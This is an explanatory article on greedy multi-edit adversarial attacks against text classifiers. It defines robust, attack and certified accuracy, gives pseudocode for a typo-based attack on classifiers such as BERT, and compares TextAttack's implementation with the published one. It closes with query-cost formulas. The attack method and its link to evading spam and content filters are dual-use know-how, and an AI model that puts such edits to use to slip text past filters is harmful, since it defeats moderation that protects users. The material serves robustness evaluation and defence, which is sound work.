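# Greedy multi-edit attacks on text classifiers: what they cost and when they overstate robustness

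## Text edits, confidence and worst-case accuracy

A greedy multi-edit attack tests how easily small changes to a text, such as typos or synonym swaps, make a text classifier give a wrong answer. The tester tries every permitted single change, keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and then looks for another change to add to it. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked film-review classifiers this way in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. The procedure takes little computation, but it can overlook a damaging combination of changes and so make the classifier look more robust than it is. Measuring how much it overstates robustness first requires a definition of worst-case accuracy.

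### Scores, confidence and labels

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or one of four news topics. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. The network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any number, and predicts the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

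Pruthi and colleagues use the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as an example. Its correct label is positive. If a classifier gives it a logit of 2.1 for positive and −0.9 for negative (invented scores), *e* to the power 2.1 is about 8.17 and *e* to the power −0.9 is about 0.41, so the probability of positive is 8.17 / (8.17 + 0.41), or about 0.95. This is the classifier's **confidence**, which here always means the probability given to the correct label, even when another label scores higher. The **margin** is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit of any other label, in this case 2.1 − (−0.9) = 3.0.

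Pruthi and colleagues report that swapping two letters, so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", was enough to change the predicted label to negative. If the logits moved to 0.2 for positive and 0.6 for negative (again, invented numbers), confidence would drop to 0.40 and the margin to −0.4, and a margin below zero means that the classifier is wrong.

With two labels, tracking confidence is equivalent to tracking the margin, because confidence falls below one half exactly when the margin falls below zero. With more labels, the edit that leaves the lowest confidence is not always the edit closest to causing an error. For example, a news classifier with four topics is right at a confidence of 0.40 if each of the other topics gets 0.20, but wrong at a confidence of 0.45 if one other topic gets 0.50.

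### Edits and edit sets

An **edit** is one allowed change to a text. Pruthi and colleagues allow four kinds of character edit:

- swap two neighbouring letters ("beuatiful");
- drop a letter ("dwnbeat", which also turned the example review negative);
- add a letter ("darkiness");
- replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard ("triunph").

Their edits never change the first or last letter of a word, and they skip words of fewer than four letters and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). These restrictions come from psycholinguistic studies in which people could still read words whose inner letters were jumbled.

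Such restrictions matter because the test scores every edited text against the original's label. If an edit changes the meaning for a human reader, a changed answer may not be an error. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on 50 reviews that their attack had edited and the classifier had then mislabelled. The sentiment still matched the original label in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

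Word substitutions replace a whole word, normally with a synonym. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) describe a review praising a film of a kind that Hollywood "too rarely provides". Replacing "provides" with "gives" changed the predicted label from positive to negative. It is harder to be sure that word substitutions preserve meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier study that found that 56.5% of its own attacks, which replaced words or word pieces, changed the meaning of the sentence.

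The **edit set** of a text is the set of all versions of it that the test allows, normally including the original. The **order** of an attack is the maximum number of edits it may combine in one text. Suppose a test permits only swaps, under the restrictions above, and at most one per word. The example review has five words long enough to edit, with 4, 7, 6, 5 and 5 possible swaps, or 27 in all. Its edit set at order one therefore has 28 members, including the original. Order two adds 289 combinations of swaps in two different words, for a total of 317.

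Published edit sets differ greatly in size because their rules differ. Huang and colleagues let each character be replaced by only one neighbouring key, which gives the short review "you've seen them a million times" 2,951 possible versions with up to three typos. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allow one typo in every word at once and let any letter replace an inner one, so the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows any number of synonym swaps and reports a median of 10^31 versions per review for a collection of longer film reviews.

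Studies count edits differently, so an accuracy "under two edits" means little without the counting rules. Many studies limit the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Hello" is at distance one from "Hallo" and two from "Haloo". Swapping two different neighbouring letters counts as two edits by this measure, though Pruthi and colleagues count it as one. For word substitutions, the natural count is the number of words replaced, and *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) calls the largest number that a classifier can withstand its robustness radius.

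A **query** is one run of the classifier on one version of a text. Later sections measure how much computation a search takes by counting its queries. Checking the whole order-two edit set of the example review would take 317 queries.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unedited texts that the classifier labels correctly. **Robust accuracy** asks for more: the classifier must be right on every member of a text's edit set. For N texts,

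robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : x′ ∈ B(xᵢ) }

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its correct label, B(xᵢ) its edit set, and f(x′) the label the classifier predicts for the version x′. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the worst result in the edit set, and the sum divided by N averages these worst results over the texts. Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. both define robustness this way, apart from notation. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) expresses the condition for a single text through the margin, which must stay above zero for every version within the permitted distance.

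Because the measure takes the minimum over each edit set, a text counts as correct only if the classifier predicts every version in the set correctly. The table shows three invented texts, each with an edit set of four versions, the original and three swaps. A 1 marks a correct prediction.

| Text and correct label | Original | First swap | Second swap | Third swap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
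| "Warm and generous comedy" (positive) | 1 | "Wram": 1 | "genreous": 1 | "coemdy": 1 | 1 |
| "A dreadful script" (negative) | 1 | "draedful": 0 | "scirpt": 1 | "scrpit": 1 | 0 |
| "Hardly a masterpiece" (negative) | 0 | "Hadrly": 0 | "masterpeice": 1 | "mastrepiece": 0 | 0 |

The classifier labels two of the three originals correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 67%. Its robust accuracy is 33%, because only the comedy review is labeled correctly after every swap. "A dreadful script" counts as not robust because the classifier mislabels one version of it, regardless of how many others it labels correctly. "Hardly a masterpiece" also counts as not robust because the classifier mislabels the original, even though a typo happens to correct the label.

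Computing that minimum exactly can require a query for every member of the edit set, which is why most studies report something else. Three quantities need separate names:

- Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed combination of edits.
- **Attack accuracy** is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched for a failure, and it can only equal or exceed robust accuracy.
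- **Certified accuracy** is the share for which a proof shows that no allowed edit changes the correct answer, and it can only equal or fall short of robust accuracy.

If an attack leaves 60% of texts standing and a proof covers 40%, the true figure lies somewhere between.

Terms for these measures vary between papers. Huang and colleagues write "adversarial accuracy" for attack accuracy and "oracle accuracy" for the accuracy found by an exhaustive search, which tests every text in the edit set. Other studies give an **attack success rate**, the share of attacked texts for which the search finds an edit that changes the answer. If the tester attacks only texts that the classifier labelled correctly at first, the success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a success rate of 50%.

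### Chosen misspellings and random ones

Worst-case accuracy is worth measuring for some classifiers because people misspell words deliberately to evade them. Spammers do this to get messages past filters while keeping them readable. Pruthi and colleagues cite this as a real, long-standing attack, unlike most of those studied on image classifiers. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) separates intentional from unintentional misspellings for the same reason, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes people who deliberately misspell hateful words to evade content filters.

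In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three messaging apps, three online anti-spam services and 11 openly available models against manipulated text messages, and found all of them vulnerable. They assumed an attacker who cannot see inside the filter but can send it messages and observe the verdicts, which is enough to discover which misspellings get past it.

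No attacker who keeps to the allowed edits can push accuracy on the tested texts below the robust accuracy, however long they try and whatever method they use. Robust accuracy does not predict how often such an attacker will succeed, because a real adversary may manage only a few queries, as Pruthi and colleagues note.

Many typo tests estimate a classifier's average performance over random edits, but robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed edit. An edit is random if chance picks it from the allowed edits and adversarial if someone picks it for its effect on the classifier, so the same misspelling can be either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a comparison of 41 models, applies a single random draw of typos to 500 user requests. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) simulates common typing mistakes at rates from 5% to 40% and gives every model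 the same misspelled texts. These are sensible tests of how a system handles careless typing, and they can produce surprising results. In the 41-model comparison, the model with the highest accuracy on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a closely related model did.

If each text in the invented table gets one of its three swaps at random, the expected accuracy is the average of 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which is 67%. Accuracy on the original texts is also 67%, so typos would appear harmless in a random test, even though robust accuracy is half that, at 33%.

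Real texts behave similarly because most of their words hardly affect the label. Sperduti and Moreo recount a 2007 experiment in which noise in up to 40% of the words harmed topic classifiers less than expected. The experimenters suspected that much of the noise had landed on uninformative words. *ContiGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity detectors, makes the same observation about words irrelevant to toxicity, so its test data contain misspellings only in words selected for their influence on the verdict.

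Drawing more random edits and keeping the worst result turns a random test into an attack, but a weak one. Suppose that exactly one of the 316 edited versions of the example review fools the classifier. A tester who tries 100 different versions at random has about a 32% chance of finding it. If there were instead hundreds of millions of versions, as Jones and colleagues count for four words, the same 100 tries would have a chance of less than one in four million.

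Training on random typos also gives little protection against typos chosen to fool the classifier. Huang and colleagues added randomly misspelled reviews to the training data of a small character-level network, then checked every combination of up to three typos. Robust accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 13.7%, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 79.8%.

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) directly compared ways of choosing where to place typos. The experiment used BERT, a widely used language model, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, and ranked words by the gradient, a measure of how strongly the model's error responds to each word. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean reviews, 91.7% with one typo in the least influential word, 86.1% with one in a random word, and 69.0% with one in the most influential word. The random-word figure probably overstates the harm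 of a true accident, because the published procedure tries the available typos for the selected word and stops when one changes the answer. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit at every permitted position, and one edit reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on similar reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. The two experiments allow different edits, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

Sun and colleagues found that typos in influential words lowered accuracy more than typos in randomly chosen words, but this ranking reversed with more typos per review. At seven typos, accuracy was 53.0% when they targeted influential words and 51.6% when they picked words at random; at ten, it was 53.0% and 39.3%. The targeted method stopped lowering accuracy because it kept selecting the words with the largest gradients, which already contained typos.

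## Building the attack one edit at a time

A year before Sun and colleagues published their method, Pruthi and colleagues had built an attack that misspells words one at a time and never edits the same word twice. It queries the classifier again after every edit, so each choice takes the earlier edits into account. The attack needs only the label and confidence that the classifier returns, not its gradients or other internals. An attacker who sees only labels, like the one Salman and colleagues assumed, could try the first round of edits but would have no score for choosing which one to build on.

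### The procedure

For a text with a known correct label, the attack runs as follows.

1. Query the classifier on the original text. If the label is already wrong, count the text as misclassified and stop.
2. List every permitted edit: each swap, drop, addition or keyboard replacement that touches only the internal characters of a word. Skip stopwords and words of fewer than four characters.
3. Query each edited text in turn. If one of them changes the predicted label, stop, because the attack has succeeded.
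4. If none does, keep the edit that left the lowest confidence.
5. List the permitted edits to the remaining words, each combined with the edits kept so far.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the label changes or the text contains as many edits as the order allows.

In pseudocode:

```
function greedy_attack(classifier, text, label, order):
    prediction, confidence = classifier(text)            # one query
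    if prediction != label: return text                  # wrong before any edit
    current = text
    edited = empty set                                   # positions of edited words
    repeat order times:
        best = none
        lowest = infinity
        for each position p in current:
            word = the word at p
            if p in edited or word is a stopword or length(word) < 4:
                continue with the next position
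            for each version v of word with one internal
                    swap, drop, addition or keyboard replacement:
                candidate = current with v at position p
                prediction, confidence = classifier(candidate)   # one query
                if prediction != label: return candidate         # success
                if confidence < lowest:
                    lowest = confidence
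                    best = candidate
                    best_position = p
        if best is none: return none                     # no word left to edit
        current = best
        add best_position to edited
    return none                                          # the text survived
```

The tester runs this function on every text, and attack accuracy is the share of texts for which it returns "none". Pruthi and colleagues ran it at orders one and two and note that higher orders work the same way.

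With one edit, the search is exhaustive because it stops early only when it finds a failure, so the accuracy it gives is the robust accuracy for that edit set. With two or more edits, it tests only combinations that contain the edit it kept, so the accuracy it gives is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### A two-round example

This example uses an invented review, "A sharp and clever film", whose correct label is positive. The test permits only swaps, up to order two, and "A" and "and" can't be edited. "Sharp" has two possible swaps, "clever" has three and "film" has one. The confidences below are also invented, and the margins follow from them.

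| Query | Text | Confidence | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sharp and clever film | 0.94 | 2.75 | correct |
| 2 | A sahrp and clever film | 0.88 | 1.99 | correct |
| 3 | A shrap and clever film | 0.81 | 1.45 | correct |
| 4 | A sharp and celver film | 0.71 | 0.90 | correct |
| 5 | A sharp and clveer film | 0.62 | 0.49 | correct; lowest of round one, so kept |
| 6 | A sharp and cleevr film | 0.77 | 1.21 | correct |
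| 7 | A sharp and clever flim | 0.93 | 2.59 | correct |
| 8 | A sahrp and clveer film | 0.55 | 0.20 | correct |
| 9 | A shrap and clveer film | 0.38 | −0.49 | wrong; the attack stops |

Round one covers queries 2 to 7. None of the six swaps changes the label, so this review counts as robust at order one. The search keeps "clveer" and starts round two with the two words it has not changed. The second query of that round lowers confidence below one half, and the search ends without trying "flim" together with "clveer".

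The attack scores every edit again in round two because an edit's effect can depend on the edits already made. "Shrap" lowered the margin by 1.30 on its own but by only 0.98 after "clveer", because the two typos' effects partly overlapped. In other texts, an edit may lower the margin more after another edit than it did alone.

Some attacks skip this rescoring to save queries. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the earlier character attacks DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank words by importance once and do not revise the ranking after an edit. Their own greedy character attack, Charmer (2024), revises the ranking after an edit.

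### Choices in the design

Pruthi and colleagues rank edits by confidence, while Charmer ranks them by margin. For film reviews with two labels, both give the same ranking, apart from rounding. In common 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so an edit that lowers the margin from 25 to 20 doesn't change the computed confidence.

With more than two labels, the two scores can favour different edits. Suppose one edit to a business story leaves a news classifier with a probability of 0.40 for business and 0.20 for each of three other topics. Another edit leaves 0.45 for business and 0.44 for technology. A search by confidence keeps the first edit, whose margin is 0.69, while a search by margin keeps the second, whose margin is 0.02. After the second edit, a small further shift towards technology would make the classifier wrong. The attack succeeds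 when another label overtakes the correct one, so the margin is the better guide here.

The argument for using confidence is mostly practical, because some services return a probability and no logits. But a tester who receives the probabilities of all labels can still recover the margin, because the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here ln(0.45/0.44).

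An attack can allow one edit per word or several. Limiting it to one helps keep the text readable, since a word with one internal typo is usually easy to read but three typos may make it hard to read. The limit also stops the search from using queries on edits that undo earlier ones, such as dropping a letter it has just added. But a spammer has no reason to follow this rule, and it keeps the search from further damaging the word that matters most.

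Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how much this rule and four related limits help a defender. They ran Charmer, with up to ten edits per review, against BERT protected by two defences. One was the word-recognition model of Pruthi and colleagues, which tries to restore misspelled words before they reach the classifier, and the other was the encoding method of Jones and colleagues. They first imposed all five limits and then lifted one at a time.

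| Limit lifted | Attack success, word recognition | Attack success, robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No words under four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Last character fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lower-case English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |

The one-edit rule made little difference in this test, but requiring the first and last characters to stay the same made a large difference, as did banning capitals, digits, punctuation and spaces. One successful attack replaced a letter with a space, turning "charming" into "ch rming", which the word-recognition model read as "cold running".

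The five limits hardly helped a classifier that had no defence. Charmer succeeded on 96.65% of reviews with all of them in force and on 100% with none. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue for relaxing the limits because a reader can lose one word and still understand the opinion of a whole sentence. That is reasonable for sentiment, but the stricter limits make it more likely that readers will give an edited text its original label. If the limits are relaxed, someone has to check that readers still do.

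The 2019 description does not specify which edit to choose when two give the same lowest confidence. If both change the same word and the classifier treats the results as the same input, the choice does not matter, because the search will not edit that word again. Choosing between edits to different words can affect the outcome, because it determines which words the search can still edit.

When candidates tie, keeping the first one, as the pseudocode does, makes the test repeatable but favours words near the start of the text. A tester can also choose among them at random, record the seed, and repeat the run with different seeds to see how much the accuracy depends on ties. Keeping all the tied candidates avoids the choice but makes the search wider.

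To measure attack accuracy, the search can stop at the first edit that changes the label, because the metric depends only on whether the search found a failure. The order in which it tries the edits then affects how soon a successful round ends, but not whether the round succeeds. Trying every edit in the round takes more queries, but it shows how many edits fool the classifier and which does so most strongly, which is useful when collecting examples for retraining.

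Charmer scores every candidate in a round, then checks only the one with the lowest margin. This still finds a successful candidate whenever the round contains one, because if any candidate has a margin below zero, the one with the lowest margin does too.

A tester also has to decide what to do when every edit in a round raises confidence. The 2019 procedure keeps the edit that raises it least and continues. The only reason to stop there would be to save queries, and stopping would rule out success in a later round.

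### The TextAttack version

Testers can run the attack without programming it from scratch by using TextAttack, an open-source Python library that builds published attacks from interchangeable parts: a set of edits, limits on their use, a goal and a search method. Its recipe for the 2019 attack has the same four kinds of edit and the same limits as the paper, including one edit per word. The recipe's score is one minus the probability of the correct label, so it also ranks edits by confidence. Three details differ from the paper or can mislead someone trying to reproduce it.

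The recipe allows one edited word by default, so its default results are comparable to the one-edit accuracies of Pruthi and colleagues. Comparing with their two-edit figures requires raising the setting to two.

The recipe also tries far fewer additions. Pruthi and colleagues describe trying all possible edits, but TextAttack's *Word Swap by Random Character Insertion* draws one random letter for each position and stops one position early, so it never adds a letter just before the last one. The word "clever" has five internal gaps, so there are 130 ways to add one of 26 letters, and the library tries four of them. Two runs on the same text can therefore test different edits and produce different results. The recipe does cover every internal pair for swaps and every internal letter for drops, even though TextAttack calls its drop code *Word Swap by Random Character Deletion*.

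At order one, the missing additions can only make a classifier look more robust than it would under the full attack, and additions were the most damaging kind of edit in 2019. To run the published attack, a tester would need to replace this component with one that tries every letter in every gap.

The last difference is that TextAttack scores every candidate in a round but checks for success only on the one with the lowest confidence in the correct label. This works with two labels, because if any candidate is misclassified, the one with the lowest confidence is too. With three or more labels, it can miss a success. If one edit lowers a news classifier's confidence in the correct label to 0.40 without changing its prediction, and another lowers it to 0.45 but does change the prediction, the search keeps the first. At the default of one edit, it then finds no further edits to try and reports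 that the attack failed, although it has already queried a text that the classifier mislabels. Checking every candidate, as the 2019 procedure does, fixes this without extra queries, and so does ranking by margin.

When candidates tie, the same code may check one for success and build on another. It checks the first of the tied candidates but chooses the text to build on with a separate sort, and the default sort in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, may not keep tied items in their original order.

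TextAttack also lets the tester count an attack as successful once the classifier's confidence falls below a chosen threshold, whatever the predicted label. This suits a spam filter that blocks messages only at, say, 90% confidence or higher, because an attacker only needs to bring the confidence below 90%. The resulting success rate is not comparable with the 2019 figures, which count changed labels.

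TextAttack does not attack texts that the classifier already mislabels, so subtracting its reported success rate from 100% can overstate the classifier's accuracy under attack. In an example with another attack in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the classifier mislabelled 43 of 200 texts before the attack. The attack succeeded on 81.5% of the other 157, so accuracy under attack was 14.5% across all 200 texts, rather than 18.5%.

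### Results from 2019 and a later rerun

Pruthi and colleagues tested four classifiers on sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection labelled positive or negative. One was BERT, which reads words in pieces. The other three were BiLSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions. One of these took in whole words, another single characters, and the third both. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one edit (before the slash) and two edits (after it).

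| Edits allowed | BERT | BiLSTM, words | BiLSTM, characters | BiLSTM, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 80.5 |
| Swaps | 64.1 / 47.4 | 64.3 / 53.6 | 53.6 / 42.9 | 63.9 / 52.3 |
| Drops | 59.2 / 39.9 | 63.7 / 52.7 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 62.8 / 50.8 |
| Additions | 46.2 / 26.4 | 60.0 / 43.2 | 33.8 / 14.8 | 57.8 / 39.8 |
| Keyboard | 54.3 / 34.9 | 60.2 / 42.4 | 40.8 / 22.0 | 58.4 / 40.8 |
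| All four kinds | 45.8 / 24.6 | 58.6 / 40.2 | 32.6 / 14.0 | 56.6 / 35.6 |

BERT was the most accurate classifier on unedited reviews, but after one edit it was less accurate than two of the BiLSTMs. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can create. The word-level network treats almost every misspelling as the same unknown word, while each misspelling gives BERT and the character-level network a new input.

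Additions account for nearly all of BERT's loss of accuracy at order one. Additions alone lowered accuracy to 46.2%, and allowing the other three kinds of edit lowered it by only another 0.4 points.

BERT's 24.6% accuracy under attack is far below the 50% that random guessing would achieve on these reviews. This is expected because the attack searches for a failure on each text separately. A classifier that made a new random guess for every edited version of a text would score even lower.

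Pruthi and colleagues also attacked BERT on paraphrase detection, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Of 200 sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, BERT judged 178 correctly before any edits, 120 after one edit and 62 after two. The next table shows these results alongside those for film reviews and includes the defences they tried. Its figures are percentages, and the attack could use all four kinds of edit.

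| Defence for BERT | Reviews, unedited | One edit | Two edits | Paraphrases, unedited | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 | – | – | – |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | – | – | – |
| Spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
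| Word recognition with a second, broader model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | – | – | – |
| Word recognition, unknown words made neutral | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Further training helped little or made things worse. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models fit their training examples well but failed against attacks on words they had not seen misspelled. Word recognition worked much better. On film reviews, the best version replaced unrecognised words with a neutral one such as "a". On paraphrases, the same version lowered accuracy on unedited pairs by five points because it changed correctly spelled names.

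Small differences between the defences on film reviews deserve little weight because the attacks may have been tested on only 200 reviews. With all four kinds of edit, every attacked accuracy for the spell checker and the word-recognition models is a multiple of half a percentage point, as it would be with a sample of 200, and the published code has an option to test on that many. With 200 reviews, the 95% margin of error on the 75.0% would be about six points either way, and the lead over the next-best version at one edit would be four reviews.

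Abad Rocamora and colleagues reran the attack in 2024 on other BERT classifiers. It changed the label of 90.94% of the film reviews that the classifier had got right, and of 90.02% of news texts. These rates are not comparable with the two-edit results from 2019, because the rerun must have made more than two edits in many texts. The attacked news texts had an average Levenshtein distance of 6.25 from the originals, while two edits produce a distance of at most four, when both are swaps.

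Its success also varied widely by task. When the classifier had to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the attack succeeded on only 17.70% of texts, compared with 97.68% for Charmer. On MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the attack succeeded on 57.62% of texts and Charmer on 100%.

The MNLI result allows a rough test of whether the search or the edit set was at fault. Charmer's successful attacks there had an average distance of 1.14, so at least 86% of them changed a single character. A search that tries every permitted edit in its first round will find any permitted one-character edit that changes the label. For at least 28% of the texts, then, the edit that changed the label must have been one that the 2019 rules forbid, such as a changed first letter, unless the rerun left out some permitted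 edits or overlooked a changed label, as TextAttack's version can.

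## Counting queries: greedy against exhaustive search

A greedy search needs fewer queries than an exhaustive search because it leaves most combinations of edits untried. The number of queries saved depends on n, the number of positions in the text the search may edit; k, the number of edits available at each position; and m, the order. A position can be a word or a single character, depending on the test. The formulas below assume at most one edit per position, as in the 2019 attack, and the same number of available edits at every position.

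### The two formulas

An exhaustive search queries every member of the edit set. To build a version with exactly j edits, the search picks j of the n positions and then one of the k edits at each. There are C(n, j) = n! / (j! × (n − j)!) ways to pick the positions and kʲ ways to pick the edits. Adding these up from zero edits (the original text) to m gives

exhaustive queries = Σ C(n, j) × kʲ, for j = 0 to m

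A greedy search spends one query on the original and k × n on the first round. It then keeps one edit and leaves that position alone, so the second round costs at most k × (n − 1), and so on for m rounds:

greedy queries ≤ 1 + k × [n + (n − 1) + … + (n − m + 1)]

The sum in brackets equals mn − m(m − 1)/2, so the total never exceeds 1 + kmn.

At order one, both searches need 1 + kn queries. At higher orders, when n is much larger than m, exhaustive search needs roughly (kn)^(m−1) / (m × m!) times as many queries as greedy search. This ratio is kn/4 at order two, so for a text with 400 possible single edits, exhaustive search needs about 100 times as many queries.

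In real texts, some words have more possible edits than others. The exhaustive count is then a sum of products, one for each choice of positions. The upper bound for greedy search comes from the case where it keeps edits at the positions with the fewest options, which leaves the most edits to try later. In the "triumph" review, the word with the fewest options has four of the 27 possible swaps, so greedy search needs at most 1 + 27 + 23 = 51 queries at order two, while exhaustive search needs 317.

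### Keyboard typos in film reviews and news

With the single replacement per character that Huang and colleagues allow, each replaceable character is a position and k is 1. They report the size of the largest edit set among their test texts, which for film reviews is 206 with one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three. The formula reproduces all three figures with n = 205:

- the original and 205 single typos make 206;
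- 205 × 204 / 2 = 20,910 pairs bring the total to 21,116;
- 205 × 204 × 203 / 6 = 1,414,910 triples bring it to 1,436,026.

Greedy search at order three needs at most 1 + 205 + 204 + 203 = 613 queries for the same review, about 2,300 times fewer than exhaustive search.

For news texts, the largest sets have 722 members when one typo is allowed and 260,282 when two are allowed, which fits n = 721. At order two, greedy search needs at most 1 + 721 + 720 = 1,442 queries, about 180 times fewer than exhaustive search. The table uses the formulas to extend both cases one order beyond the published counts.

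| Largest text | Order | Exhaustive | Greedy, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review (n = 205) | 1 | 206 | 206 | 1 |
| | 2 | 21,116 | 410 | 52 |
| | 3 | 1,436,026 | 613 | 2,343 |
| | 4 | 72,888,981 | 815 | 89,434 |
| News text (n = 721) | 1 | 722 | 722 | 1 |
| | 2 | 260,282 | 1,442 | 181 |
| | 3 | 62,468,162 | 2,161 | 28,907 |

Huang and colleagues stopped their exhaustive checks at three typos for film reviews and two for news because allowing one more would have taken too much computation. Each additional typo adds only about 200 queries to the greedy search of the film review, but multiplies the exhaustive count by 50 or more.

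These are the worst cases in each collection, and greedy search reduces the number of queries by a smaller factor on shorter texts. For the 26-letter text "you've seen them a million times", greedy search at order three needs at most 76 queries, about 39 times fewer than checking all 2,951 misspelled versions.

The same table gives counts of 49, 674 and 5,136 for synonym replacements in film reviews. No single n and k produce these figures, because some words have many synonyms and others have none. If the synonyms of different words combine freely, no single review could produce all three counts, so the largest sets at different orders presumably come from different reviews.

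### What O(l) leaves out

Pruthi and colleagues state in a footnote that the greedy attack has complexity O(l) instead of O(l^m), where l is the length of the sentence and m the order. This notation describes growth and omits constant factors. With k and m fixed, the greedy bound grows in proportion to the number of editable positions, and so roughly with the length of the text. The largest term of the exhaustive count is about (kn)^m / m!, which grows as the m-th power of the length. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly doubles the number of greedy queries, while at order three it multiplies the number of exhaustive queries by about eight.

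The footnote is right on these terms, but the factors it drops matter to someone paying for the queries. The number of greedy queries is proportional to both k and m, so allowing 100 edits per word instead of one takes 100 times as many queries. The exhaustive count includes k raised to the power m, so at order three the same change makes the largest term a million times larger.

When the order is fixed, the number of queries in an exhaustive search grows polynomially with the length of the text. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* proves this for word replacements by bounding the size of the edit set with a polynomial in the number of words and the number of candidates per word. The number of queries grows exponentially as the order increases. Even a polynomial number of queries can be too many to run, as the counts for news texts show.

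The footnote also assumes that the order is fixed regardless of text length. Many attacks keep editing until they succeed or run out of words. Greedy search may then need n rounds, and its bound becomes 1 + k × n(n + 1)/2, which is quadratic in length. A limit set as a share of the words, such as 10%, also gives quadratic growth, with a smaller constant. With no limit, the exhaustive count becomes (1 + k)^n, which is exponential in length.

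Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, state that the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length when a greedy search may replace every word, and their measurements agree. Their averages for successful attacks grow more slowly. Against BERT, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, greedy search used an average of 69 queries on short film reviews and 1,480 on Yelp reviews of businesses. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, put the average length of these two kinds of review at 20 and 157 words. The Yelp reviews were therefore about eight times as long and took about 21 times as many queries, whereas quadratic growth would have meant about 60 times as many. This is probably because successful attacks on long reviews stop well before changing every word.

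Character attacks also slow down on long texts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues reran the 2019 attack, it took an average of 4.9 seconds per film review and 49.5 seconds per news text. The standard deviation for news was 48 seconds, almost as large as the average, so some texts must have taken far longer than others.

### How the edit set drives the cost

The choice of permitted edits can affect the query count more than the length of the text does. The attack on the "triumph" review has 27 possible swaps. Allowing it to drop or add letters under the 2019 rules adds 32 drops and 962 additions, for a total of 1,021 single edits, not counting keyboard replacements. With at most two edited words, this raises the exhaustive count from 317 to 415,960 and the greedy bound from 51 to 1,878.

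These totals count edits, and different edits sometimes produce the same text. For example, adding an "l" just before or just after the first "l" in "relentless" gives the same misspelling. A search that skips duplicates needs slightly fewer queries than the formulas give.

Jones and colleagues estimate that the film reviews in their test have an average of 5 million versions each when an attacker may make one typo in each of up to two words. Their attack, unlike the 2019 one, may edit short words. Five million versions per review implies a little over 3,000 possible single edits, so greedy search would need roughly 6,000 queries.

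When the attacker may edit every word, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, which is the product of the number of forms each word can take. If its first and last letters stay fixed, "movie" has 101 distinct additions, 75 replacements, 3 deletions and 2 swaps, so it has 182 forms including the correct one. "The" and "was" have 78 forms each and "miserable" has 390, and 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320. Greedy search needs at most 2,331 queries to edit all four words.

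| Text and permitted edits | Words edited, at most | Exhaustive | Greedy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Triumph" review, swaps | 2 | 317 | 51 |
| "Triumph" review, swaps, drops and additions | 2 | 415,960 | 1,878 |
| "The movie was miserable", rules of Jones and colleagues | 2 | 164,843 | 1,372 |
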